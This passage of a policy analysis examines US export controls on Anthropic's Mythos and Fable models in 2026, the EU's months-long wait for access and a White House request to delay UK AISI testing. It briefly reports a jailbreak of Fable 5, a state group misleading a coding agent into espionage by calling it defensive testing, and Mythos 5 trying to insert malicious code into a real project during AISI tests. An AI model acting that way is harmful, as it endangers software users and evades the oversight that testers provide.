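However, the rule applies only if the technology is "released", and using a model over a network probably does not count as a release. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS issued opinions that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on the BIS website in June. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote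 access under export control, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to do so.

The government could reply in two ways. The first is to argue that access ultimately amounts to release because it makes distillation possible. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model a release.

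The other reply is that some answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers answers that would help with a cyberattack. This is the better argument, at least for a working exploit. But it does not apply to most of what people ask Fable 5, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, without mentioning particular kinds of answer.

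Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, arguing partly that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

The law therefore treats the forms of access differently. Giving a foreign government a copy of the weights would be an export. Letting foreign officials read controlled source code at a developer's offices would probably fall under the deemed-export rule. The case for treating access as an export is weakest for API access, which is what most of these governments want. That weakness did not help anyone in June, because Anthropic faced penalties if it disobeyed, so it complied first and argued afterwards.

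### The Biden administration's attempt to rank allies

The US government had tried to write general rules for this in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule a week before leaving office. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, anywhere in the world.

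The rule favoured allies. Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could export controlled weights under an exception, but not to countries under an arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule also sorted countries into tiers for chips. It did not restrict open-weight models.

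The Trump administration announced in May 2025 it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* adds that BIS promised not to enforce the rule and to issue a replacement.

The Diffusion rule controlled model weights but not API access, so it would not have settled who could use Mythos. Even a country outside the favoured group could have paid to use a model on American servers. The rule's threshold was also based on the size of the training run, which is a crude guide to how well a model hacks. But the rule was public, and a government could look up how it was classified. The June order put Canada and Russia under the same licence requirement. Commerce could in principle have granted licences to allies one by one, but allied governments had no published criteria for qualifying.

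### The case for keeping foreign governments out

A defender of the order can argue that a hostile intelligence service may get whatever an ally has, even if the ally is friendly. Each new agency with access adds staff, contractors and accounts that an intruder could exploit. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who used to run export controls at the Commerce Department, argues that widely exported American technology inevitably ends up in China and Russia, either because sellers fail to check their customers or because criminals divert the goods. He thinks such leaks mattered less when the United States had no close competitor.

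Evidence suggests that a hostile state will use an American model if it can. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. The group had presented the work to the agent as defensive testing. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a small number of break-ins succeeded. The group used a commercial product, though, so the episode is better evidence for checking ordinary customers than for excluding allied governments.

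Safeguards offer limited protection. Anthropic admits that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find a jailbreak that works broadly. A developer that supplies the version cyber agencies want can rely only on its own logs and the agency's discipline.

The hardest problem may be that those logs cannot undo what the agency has learned. A developer can close an account in minutes, but an agency that has found an unpatched flaw in a common operating system will still know about it. Even a well-meaning ally might pass that knowledge to a third country or expose it in a breach. Given this risk, the official's remark about keeping the models locked down until the government had hardened its own systems makes some sense.

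The United States may also want to use the flaws itself. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. If so, a friendly agency with the same model might find a flaw the Americans were using and report it to the manufacturer, who would then fix it for everyone. No official has given this as a reason for the June order, but it would be a reason to limit access to the closest intelligence partners.

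Anthropic itself has argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by closing gaps in export controls and preventing rivals from copying American models. More users in more countries would make copying harder to detect. But Anthropic includes allies on the American side, so its argument supports tighter security among them much better than it supports cutting them off.

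Finally, the government had to act before it knew all the facts. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes the cautious approach as stopping the export first and judging the technical merits later. A delay might have done irreversible harm if the jailbreak had been serious, while the government could restore access if it proved minor, as it did. This is a good argument for a short suspension, but it gets weaker with each week that officials have had to examine the evidence.

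### How far the criticisms answer it

Anthropic's main objection was that other models could do the same things, so cutting off Fable 5 protected very little. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* contrasts this with the view that a dangerous ability should be controlled whether or not rivals offer it. Anthropic's argument is stronger on Fable 5, because an attacker denied that model could have used GPT-5.5 instead. But the company was defending a product with safeguards on, and its comparison covered only what the jailbreak had produced. It did not claim that other public models could match Mythos 5 with the safeguards off.

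The jailbreak was an equally poor reason to cut off Mythos 5, because its users already had the cyber safeguards lifted and didn't need to get around them. If foreign defenders were too risky as users of Mythos 5, they were already too risky on 9 June, before anyone in government cited Amazon's findings as grounds for an order. Anthropic's reply therefore answers much of the stated reason for the order, but not the general worry about leaks.

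Rozenshtein objects to the lack of standards. He considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear, and thinks Congress should set up a proper framework if the government wants to switch models on and off. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. It was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. All this makes it reasonable to suspect that politics played some part.

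This is a strong criticism of how the government acted, but it doesn't settle whether foreign governments should have access, since Congress could pass a clear and fair law that excluded all of them. Published criteria would still help allies see which security measures they needed. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary category on its control list to publish the technical thresholds that worry it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law.

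The failure to distinguish between allies and rivals is harder to defend. Lutnick cited a risk from military intelligence users in particular countries, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using that risk to justify a licence requirement that also covered everyone else. Secrets do leak through allies, but they also leak through American companies. Within two weeks Commerce had approved a list of more than 100 trusted organisations, and there is no obvious reason to think that all of them guard their accounts better than AISI does.

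The one real difference is that American courts can punish an American company that breaks the rules, but have much less power over a foreign ministry. This seems a reason to attach conditions to foreign access, such as a small number of named users, full logging and a quick way to cut them off, but not a good enough reason to exclude allied governments altogether. Excluding them also harms the United States. Chatham House argues that keeping out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation that any country would need in a shared crisis.

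R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls only work where there are physical chokepoints, such as a port or a numbered crate, and software has none. This is true of published weights, but mostly wrong for a hosted model. Anthropic's servers were an effective chokepoint, since the company could turn off both models worldwide in an evening. But it could not sort a huge number of users by nationality. Foreign governments would not pose that problem, because they apply by name.

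None of these critics has a good answer to the problem of recall, but the problem matters less as time passes, because a software flaw loses most of its value once people have installed the fix. It is therefore a reason to give an ally access some weeks later, or to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, but only a weak reason for a permanent ban. It also applies more to an intelligence service than to a testing institute that has the model for a week and tries it on artificial networks.

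The last criticism is that unreliable supply drives customers away. Reinsch lists earlier cases, including night vision equipment and commercial satellites, where strict American controls encouraged other countries to develop their own versions. CEPA, a Washington think tank that focuses on Europe, considers the new doubts about American suppliers justified. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call", and the European Commission said it underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so because Cohere sells its own models, but customers still have reason to worry about losing a supplier overnight.

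How much this should worry the US government depends on where customers can go instead. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, and that the same could happen again within days. They also doubt that most countries can build their own frontier models. The cost of such models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power. Switching to another American company would not have helped much in June either, since OpenAI also kept its newest models inside the United States. The US government could probably cut off foreign users for a few weeks without losing many customers, but each repetition makes it easier for an allied minister to justify paying for a worse model that the US government can't switch off.

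## The European Union's five-month wait for Mythos

The European Union had already spent two months asking for access to Mythos when the June order cut off foreign users. On 10 September, 156 days after Anthropic announced the model, the EU confirmed that its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing it. By then there was a newer version that ENISA could not use. The EU had no testing institute with a record like AISI's. It argued that it had banks, power grids and ministries to protect, and that it should not have to depend on a foreign company or the US government to learn how exposed they were.

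### From talks to access

In April, Politico asked eight European cyber agencies about their dealings with Anthropic. The German technology site heise, reporting on the survey, says that only Germany's BSI had been in contact with the company, and that the BSI had not tried Mythos. Gizmodo adds that some of the agencies had apparently had a limited preview, but what it involved is unknown. Either way, most of the people who defend European networks knew little about Mythos beyond what the press had reported.

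The European Commission, the EU's executive, then took up the request. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 May that it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). OpenAI had just offered the EU its own cyber model, which made the lack of progress with Anthropic more noticeable. Finance ministers wanted European banks to have access too, and the European Central Bank called in eurozone banks to discuss the risk.

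Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to press for access. Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* quotes one person familiar with the plans, who thought any final decision would probably need US approval. Quartz, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic treated US clearance as a prerequisite for giving foreign governments access. US export law did not clearly require this in May. But the White House had recently opposed a wider release, and Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon, so the company had good reason to ask first.

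That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that it would be the first EU body to do so. "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed," an ENISA spokesperson said in The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. The June order arrived before they had agreed on the conditions, so the Commission also had to negotiate with the White House. Britain's experience suggested those talks might be difficult. The prime minister's office asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

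| Period in 2026 | Days | Where ENISA's access stood |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 30 May | 53 | No offer |
| 30 May to 12 June | 13 | Offer made, terms under discussion |
| 12 to 30 June | 18 | Export order in force |
| 30 June to 10 September | 72 | Order lifted, but foreign partners' access to Mythos still unsettled |

The order therefore accounts for only 18 days of the wait, and the longest delay came after Lutnick lifted it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of ENISA's access, which the US restrictions made harder. It is not clear how much Anthropic's terms, ENISA's demands and the wait for US consent each contributed to the delay.

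Accounts also differ on whether ENISA had access earlier. On 7 July, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that ENISA had already gained restricted access. The Next Web's June article describes ENISA as still in talks, but also lists it among the bodies that the order cut off. Some journalists may have counted the offer as access. Regnier's statement in September is the clearest official confirmation of access.

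### What ENISA received

Neither side has published the terms. Regnier said only that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Glasswing members use the model over a network, through Anthropic or one of three American cloud companies, so ENISA almost certainly has API access and not the weights.

The Next Web guesses that the two sides disagreed about data protection, which systems ENISA could test, and how it could share findings with member states. The guess about data protection is plausible. The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* reports that India's cyber agency runs only small experiments because it fears exposing government and infrastructure data to a model on someone else's servers. Sharing findings would matter even more to ENISA, since national agencies, banks and utilities run most of the systems at risk and would have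 to fix any flaws it found.

ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September. According to Business Standard's source, AISI did not get it either, so Anthropic had not singled out the EU. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA also had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by then. Help Net Security lists AISI, METR and Frontier Design as the outside testers of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, and none of them is an EU body. There is no public report that ENISA has since received either version.

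The difference between versions is big enough to matter. Anthropic tested its models on 21 old bugs in open-source software, giving them the code but no hints. Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2 found 15, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). Some of the bugs may have been in the newer models' training data, so these scores probably overstate their skill. But a Mozilla engineer said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results on Firefox.

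European companies may now have another way to use Mythos. Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, without joining the programme for vetted defenders. If Anthropic sells this in Europe on the same terms, a bank in Milan can have its code checked by a newer version of Mythos than ENISA is known to have.

### The argument from sovereignty

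The EU's main argument concerns both knowledge and control. On knowledge, the EU argues that a government is responsible to its citizens for the safety of their banks and networks, and can't meet that responsibility by taking a foreign company's word. By late May, Anthropic had given the EU what Regnier called "extensive information" about the model's risks, but the Commission could not test the company's claims.

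Other evidence was available, because AISI had published its results in April. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the Commission's AI Office, told the European Parliament on 6 May that her office's own analysis showed significant capabilities, even though it had no access to the model. The argument is therefore weak when applied to how good Mythos is at hacking, but much stronger when applied to what it would find in a particular bank or ministry, which neither AISI's tests on artificial networks nor a briefing could show.

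Access is a form of dependence if another government can veto it. According to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opaque, foreign-led processes often decide who gets these models, which makes access a matter of technological sovereignty. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, told Schaefer in May that the EU must have Mythos on equal terms. A month later the US government showed that it could switch the model off.

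IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, has published a reply to talk of an American "kill switch" over Europe, noting that Anthropic's other models kept running in June and Europeans lost only the two best ones. This is a fair correction for a hospital that uses Claude for paperwork, but it is less comforting for network defenders, who wanted Mythos for work that weaker models could not do. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that such tools transform cyber defence only if access stays reliable and uninterrupted.

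However, the point about control does not really support what the EU was asking for. If access under an American veto is dependence, then ENISA became more dependent in September and will become still more so as it builds its work around the model. The point is a better argument for guaranteed terms, a plan for losing access, or a European model. The Commission seems to recognise this, as its action plan promises contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. Sandro Gozi, another member of the Parliament, made a similar point in May when he said that Europe could not depend on decisions taken elsewhere to understand its own weak points.

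### Calls for home-grown AI

The June order made this view much more popular. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Many politicians wanted faster support for Mistral, the French company and the EU's most credible developer of advanced models. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Banks had started looking for alternatives before the order. BNP Paribas, for example, had expanded its partnership with a Paris AI company, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

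The Commission had announced its own answer, the Technological Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package aims for about €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, but the Commission has not confirmed who will pay. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong European requirement. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

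The Commission is franker about cost in its July action plan, where it estimates that sovereign frontier AI needs hundreds of billions of euros, most of which would have to come from private investors. The EU is spending about €200 million on research into AI for cybersecurity under its current long-term budget. That money was not meant to pay for a frontier model, but it gives some idea of how far current spending falls short of the ambition. The Commission has also given a consortium time on European supercomputers to build an open-source model covering all 24 EU languages.

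Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe should try to match the Americans. She prefers smaller, more efficient models, and asks whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would be worth the cost. She may well be right about most office work, but a better model can make a far bigger difference in exploiting software flaws, as Mythos Preview's results on Firefox showed.

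Timing is a bigger difficulty. The Commission wants to triple Europe's data centre capacity in five to seven years, but Anthropic estimates that other developers would match Mythos within a year. Home-grown AI might reduce Europe's dependence in the 2030s, but it could not have protected a European bank in 2026. In the meantime, the Commission advises organisations to use the models they can already get, especially open-source ones. That is sensible, although those models are worse at this job.

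### The argument from uneven access

A simpler argument is that some organisations could repair their software before others. The largest American banks had Mythos by May and European banks did not. Both groups would soon face attackers with similar models, but the American banks had more time to prepare. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, told Schaefer that a failure could spread through the finance sector because banks are closely connected and still use ageing software. The US government therefore has a selfish reason to care about European banks' security, since American banks do business with them.

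This argument would apply equally to two banks in the same city if only one had the model, so it doesn't depend on sovereignty. It is also easier to address, because a developer can give similar organisations access at the same time without deciding what each government is entitled to. But it mainly supports access for banks and utilities, which the finance ministers had asked for, and only indirectly supports access for ENISA.

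Some organisations outside the United States also had access. According to The Next Web, they included some British financial institutions by 1 June. Anthropic's expansion the next day brought in organisations from many more countries, and might have resolved much of the complaint if the June order had not interrupted it.

### What American fixes leave uncovered

A defender of the restrictions can reply that Europeans didn't need Mythos to benefit from the updates that Glasswing's members issued all along, or from repairs to open-source software, which is present in 98% of codebases according to a figure the Commission cites. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to repair Firefox, and its engineer said that each round left fewer and subtler bugs. In December Anthropic disclosed that its tests had also found new flaws in macOS, Linux and the Rust compiler.

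But no American vendor will fix software it has never seen, such as a bank's own payment ledger or a ministry's land registry. Even with the code, an outsider might not do the job well, as Anthropic's test on the 21 old logic bugs suggests. A logic bug is a case where software breaks a rule it should follow. Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs when it had only the code, but 20 when the researchers also gave it the rule. The sample is small and comes from well-known open-source projects. Still, the rules behind a pension system are often known only to the people who run it, so they may be able to use the model more effectively than anyone else could.

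A fix also protects only those who install it. In a survey by ENISA, 45% of companies that manage computer systems for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). Attackers can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within days. An American fix can put European organisations that are slow to patch in more danger until they install it, because attackers can use it to find the flaw.

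Slow patching weakens the case for access too. Mythos can find a flaw and suggest a repair, but somebody still has to approve, test and install it. The Commission admits in its action plan that applying fixes is a greater challenge than releasing them. Some officials had made the same point at a hearing in May. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, did not expect a "doomsday" for lack of Mythos, and that Despina Spanou, a Commission official, said Europe must not forget the basics of security. At the time, only 21 of the 27 member states had passed national rules under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive.

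The wait probably did the most harm to organisations, such as large banks, that have a lot of their own code and enough staff to fix it quickly. A small utility that takes three months to install an update would have gained very little from a list of new flaws.

### Whether 27 countries would leak

Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested in May that Anthropic might be trying to limit the risk of leaks as well as "bureaucratic drag". He said the EU's AI Office was an unknown quantity, whereas AISI had a proven record.

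Some evidence supports the worry about leaks. On ENISA's index of national cybersecurity, 22 of the 27 member states score between 60 and 80 out of 100, but three score below 60. National incident response teams average only 54.76, and their maturity is uneven, according to InfoCom's *ENISA* (2026). Seventeen countries have a national policy for handling reports of software flaws, up from seven in 2024, but ten still have none. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in December that Europe's cybersecurity is only as strong as its weakest link, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*.

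But the offer covered one EU agency, ENISA, not 27 national ones. Anthropic can limit access to a few named users and log what they do. Glasswing was also about to admit many more organisations, so one more agency would have added little risk.

The risk of leaks arises when ENISA shares what it finds, and sending a list of unpatched flaws to all 27 member governments would be reckless. ENISA could instead tell the software's maker, and warn the organisations that use the software only once a fix or workaround exists. The risk of leaks is a good reason to restrict how ENISA shares its findings, but a poor reason to deny it access to the model.

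### Whether the EU had a claim on the model

Sovereignty gives a state authority over its own territory, but it doesn't entitle the state to a product that a foreign company has chosen not to sell there. The EU would hardly accept that another government was entitled to an unreleased European product. The EU's AI law also did not clearly help it get access before Anthropic had put Mythos on the European market.

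This is a good answer to the claim that sovereignty alone entitled the EU to Mythos, but not to a claim based on risk. If Anthropic or one of its partners finds a flaw in software that runs a European power grid, the operator has a strong claim to a warning, whoever owns the model. Security researchers routinely give such warnings to software makers. Governments can make a similar claim to test results that would help them prepare.

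The claim to use the model is weaker and rests more on shared interests. Anthropic created Glasswing to protect critical software, and much of that software is European. The US government also wants its allies' networks to be secure. These are good reasons to grant the EU access, but they don't give it a right to the model.

### Who should decide

In practice ENISA needed the consent of both Anthropic and the US government, and neither had published criteria for giving it. Anthropic chose the first partners in April, and most of the named ones were American companies. It sent nobody to the European Parliament's hearing in May, citing short notice. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that the Parliament asked for Anthropic's head of public policy at another hearing in July, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff.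 This was poor diplomacy, but there is evidence that Anthropic wanted to give Europeans access. One person familiar with the matter said in late May that the company was urgently working to widen access in Europe, and it made the offer to ENISA within days.

The US government did more to narrow access. It opposed Anthropic's expansion in the spring, cut off all foreigners in June, and then restored Mythos to American organisations first.

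A developer has some advantages in deciding who gets access, because it knows what the model can do, sees how customers use it and can change their access within hours. But it answers to its investors and prefers organisations it already does business with. It is also badly placed to judge whether a foreign agency has a spy on its staff. The US government is much better at that, and it has alliances to maintain. But it answers to American voters, so it has strong reason to put American banks first and may be tempted to use access as a bargaining chip. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the Parliament, asked Anthropic in July how it would prevent the use of its model for geopolitical gain. Greenberg said the company was working with the US government on a lasting framework that customers and other governments could rely on.

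The home government and the developer could reasonably share the decision. The government could block a particular recipient on security grounds if it gave its reasons within a fixed time, and the developer could choose among the rest. Both would have to state their security requirements in advance. If they had done so in April, ENISA could have spent the spring meeting those requirements instead of finding out what they were.

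The Commission's action plan promised a "blueprint" by the end of 2026 with criteria for choosing European users and the security measures they would need. Sioli told the Parliament in July that the blueprint would be important for choosing trusted users. A list of candidates that European authorities had already checked would save developers some work and might shorten negotiations. But the blueprint will only be guidance. It won't oblige Anthropic to accept anyone on the list, and it can't stop the US government from overruling Anthropic's choices.

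## The White House request to test models before Britain

Like ENISA, Britain's AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it on 1 September 2026, although AISI had tested the previous version that summer. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. This request was more modest than the June order, since it allowed Britain to have the models after the United States. British ministers lobbied against it, and by 12 October they were saying that AISI would get early access.

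### How AISI lost its early access and regained it

As in June, Anthropic sold the version with safeguards, now called Fable 5.1, to the general public, but gave Mythos 5.1 only to selected US organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the company's promise to work with the US government on adding "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". The article also says that Anthropic had never bypassed AISI before. That is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's report in April that AISI had tested only three models from any developer before launch. But AISI had good reason to expect Mythos 5.1. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI had received both Mythos and Fable before release.

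British officials privately worried that American companies were turning protectionist, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The government publicly pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week. Mint reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, made the same point in a letter to a parliamentary committee and acknowledged that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1.

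Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The report came out two days after Prime Minister Andy Burnham met President Trump in New York. Burnham also used the trip to promote AISI as a leader in AI safety.

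On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that AISI would be able to test the latest models before release. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers spoke with technology executives.

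Much of this story rests on people who would not give their names:

| Claim | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 went only to US organisations | Anthropic, in its announcement |
| AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 | AISI's director, in a letter that Politico reported |
| The White House asked for US testing first | Unnamed sources, including a senior US official and a British official |
| The aim was to secure US systems | The same unnamed US official |
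| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph, then Narayan on the record |

It is also uncertain whether the request was the reason AISI missed Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* treats it as the cause, but Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have complied. Nobody has published the date of the request, so it could have come after the launch. Anthropic may also have had its own reason, since it paused some outside cyber evaluations in August after several accidents, including the one at AISI (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). But a safety pause would not explain why Anthropic gave the model to US testers and not to British ones. Pressure from the US government seems the more likely explanation, whether or not the request had been made yet.

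### What AISI has tested since

AISI has published nothing to suggest that it received Mythos 5.1. None of the titles on its list of posts, which runs to 26 October, mentions the model, and its 23 October study was about the older Mythos 5 (AISI, 2026). This is only weak evidence that AISI didn't receive the model, because the British government doesn't announce every test. Narayan told Parliament in January that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

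AISI did get later models. In November it was among the outside testers of the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and in December it published results for GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unclear whether AISI received Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which came out on 22 September while the request was apparently in force. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. But he relies on Politico's report of the request, which does not establish whether AISI received these models.

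### Why a home government would want to go first

A model that finds software flaws is most dangerous when it is new, because nobody has yet used it to fix them. If US agencies have exclusive access at first, they can find and fix flaws in their own networks and learn which of their defences no longer work. Each additional user, even a friendly one, raises the risk of a leak before those repairs are finished.

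The United States can also use the time. By May, its government had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Britain reasons similarly about its own networks. When he announced AISI's renewed access, Narayan said that frontier AI had found over 1,000 possible flaws in two government trials, and that he wanted ministries to learn their weak points before attackers did. If Anthropic were a British company, British ministers would probably want to see its models first too.

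This is a good argument for a temporary head start, but it isn't a reason to withhold the model afterwards.

### How long the head start can last

The executive order that Trump signed in June allows up to 30 days of government testing before release. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper by the British defence think tank RUSI, the US government gets this preview before any other trusted partner. Suppose a developer finishes a model 30 days before launch. If US agencies have sole access for the first five days, Britain's AISI still has 25 days to test the model before launch, but if they have sole access for all 30, AISI starts on launch day, when customers already have it.

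A delay of a few days therefore does little harm to AISI's work, but a delay until release removes most of its usefulness. Ticong describes what early access had involved. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, tried to get past early safeguards, and found problems that led the company to change them. If AISI finds a weakness after launch, users are exposed to it until the developer responds.

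Testing a model after launch is still useful, but AISI can do that in addition to testing before release. Developers can change a hosted model at any time, as Anthropic did when it added a classifier to Fable 5 in June. RUSI also warns against treating access before release as inherently better, since developers admit that many of their evaluations are imperfect substitutes for real use.

Testers lose more from a short delay under the rule than other foreign users do, even though testers pose less risk. A cyber agency such as ENISA can start after launch and lose only part of the benefit. However, AISI estimated this summer that the leading open-weight models matched, on cyber tasks, closed models released four to seven months earlier, so an agency that waits that long will get the model at about the same time as attackers get something similar.

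The official's stated aim of making US systems secure sets no time limit, because no government ever finishes repairing its software and agencies could always say they needed another month. Allies also cannot see which models the rule covers. RUSI criticises the executive order for using a classified threshold, and contrasts it with the published powers of the EU's AI Office. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the White House met technology companies in August to finalise its review process, but that it was still unclear whether it would ever publish the details. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that prominent groups on the left and right had asked for the framework's release.

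The official's reasoning also fits badly with Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 to American organisations outside the government on 1 September. By that reasoning, the release should have waited until federal agencies had finished their urgent repairs, and once they had, AISI could have had the model too. One could reply that American companies are easier to supervise, but that argument is about whom to trust, which the June order had already raised, rather than who goes first.

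The testing of GPT-6 Astra shows that the two governments can take turns. AISI tested the model before release despite its "critical" rating for cybersecurity. If the official was right that US agencies had gone first with every new model, they had at least begun testing Astra before AISI did, and AISI still had time to test it. The same could be true of Mythos and Fable in the spring. The official may have described the usual order correctly, but that would not explain why AISI missed Mythos 5.1 altogether.

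### What the request cost both countries

Britain could fairly complain that the White House had ignored its record. In April 2024 the two countries' institutes had agreed to share access to models, and AISI had since produced findings that US agencies and developers could use. The official's stated reason, that the developers are American, would also apply to a government that had never tested a model. The request singled out AISI, probably because it was the foreign body that regularly received models before launch.

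The one respectable reason to be wary of AISI in particular was its security. During its tests in July, AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model had used it to try to get malicious code into a real project. A US official could reasonably have wanted AISI to fix its security before it received an even stronger model. However, nobody is reported to have given this reason, and AISI was already making fixes. On 1 October it published an update on what it had changed and what remained to be done.

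The accident was also a reason to want AISI's opinion of Mythos 5.1. Ticong reports that in an Anthropic test, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. That would be a large improvement, but the figures are Anthropic's own, and the company warned that they do not predict real-world behaviour. AISI had the tasks and records from July, so it could have checked whether the new model behaved better on the same tasks. Fable 5.1 uses the same underlying model, so the answer mattered to the public as well as to the few organisations with Mythos.

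The two institutes also lose the benefits of joint testing when they can only work one after the other. In 2024, their joint tests before release let each check the other's methods while the developer could still make changes. They worked together again in July 2026, but on Kimi K3, which anyone could download. If AISI has to wait until CAISI has finished, the Americans give up a second opinion when it would be most useful.

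A more lasting problem is that the arrangement was so easy to interrupt. In June, Commerce issued a legal order, which Anthropic could in principle have challenged in court. The September request had no legal force, and Anthropic appears to have complied anyway. A developer has good reasons to comply. RUSI pointed out in June that the government can order companies to provide what they now offer voluntarily, and that being a trusted partner of the US government is worth money. AISI could not insist on access either, since its arrangement was voluntary.

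### Whether the reversal shows the alliance working

A defender of the present arrangement can say that this is how allies settle disagreements. Britain objected, its ministers talked to the Americans, and the Telegraph reported the reversal 17 days after Politico's report. AISI certainly missed one restricted model and may have missed a few others. A legal right to test might have taken years to negotiate, and it would not have settled the dispute any faster in September.

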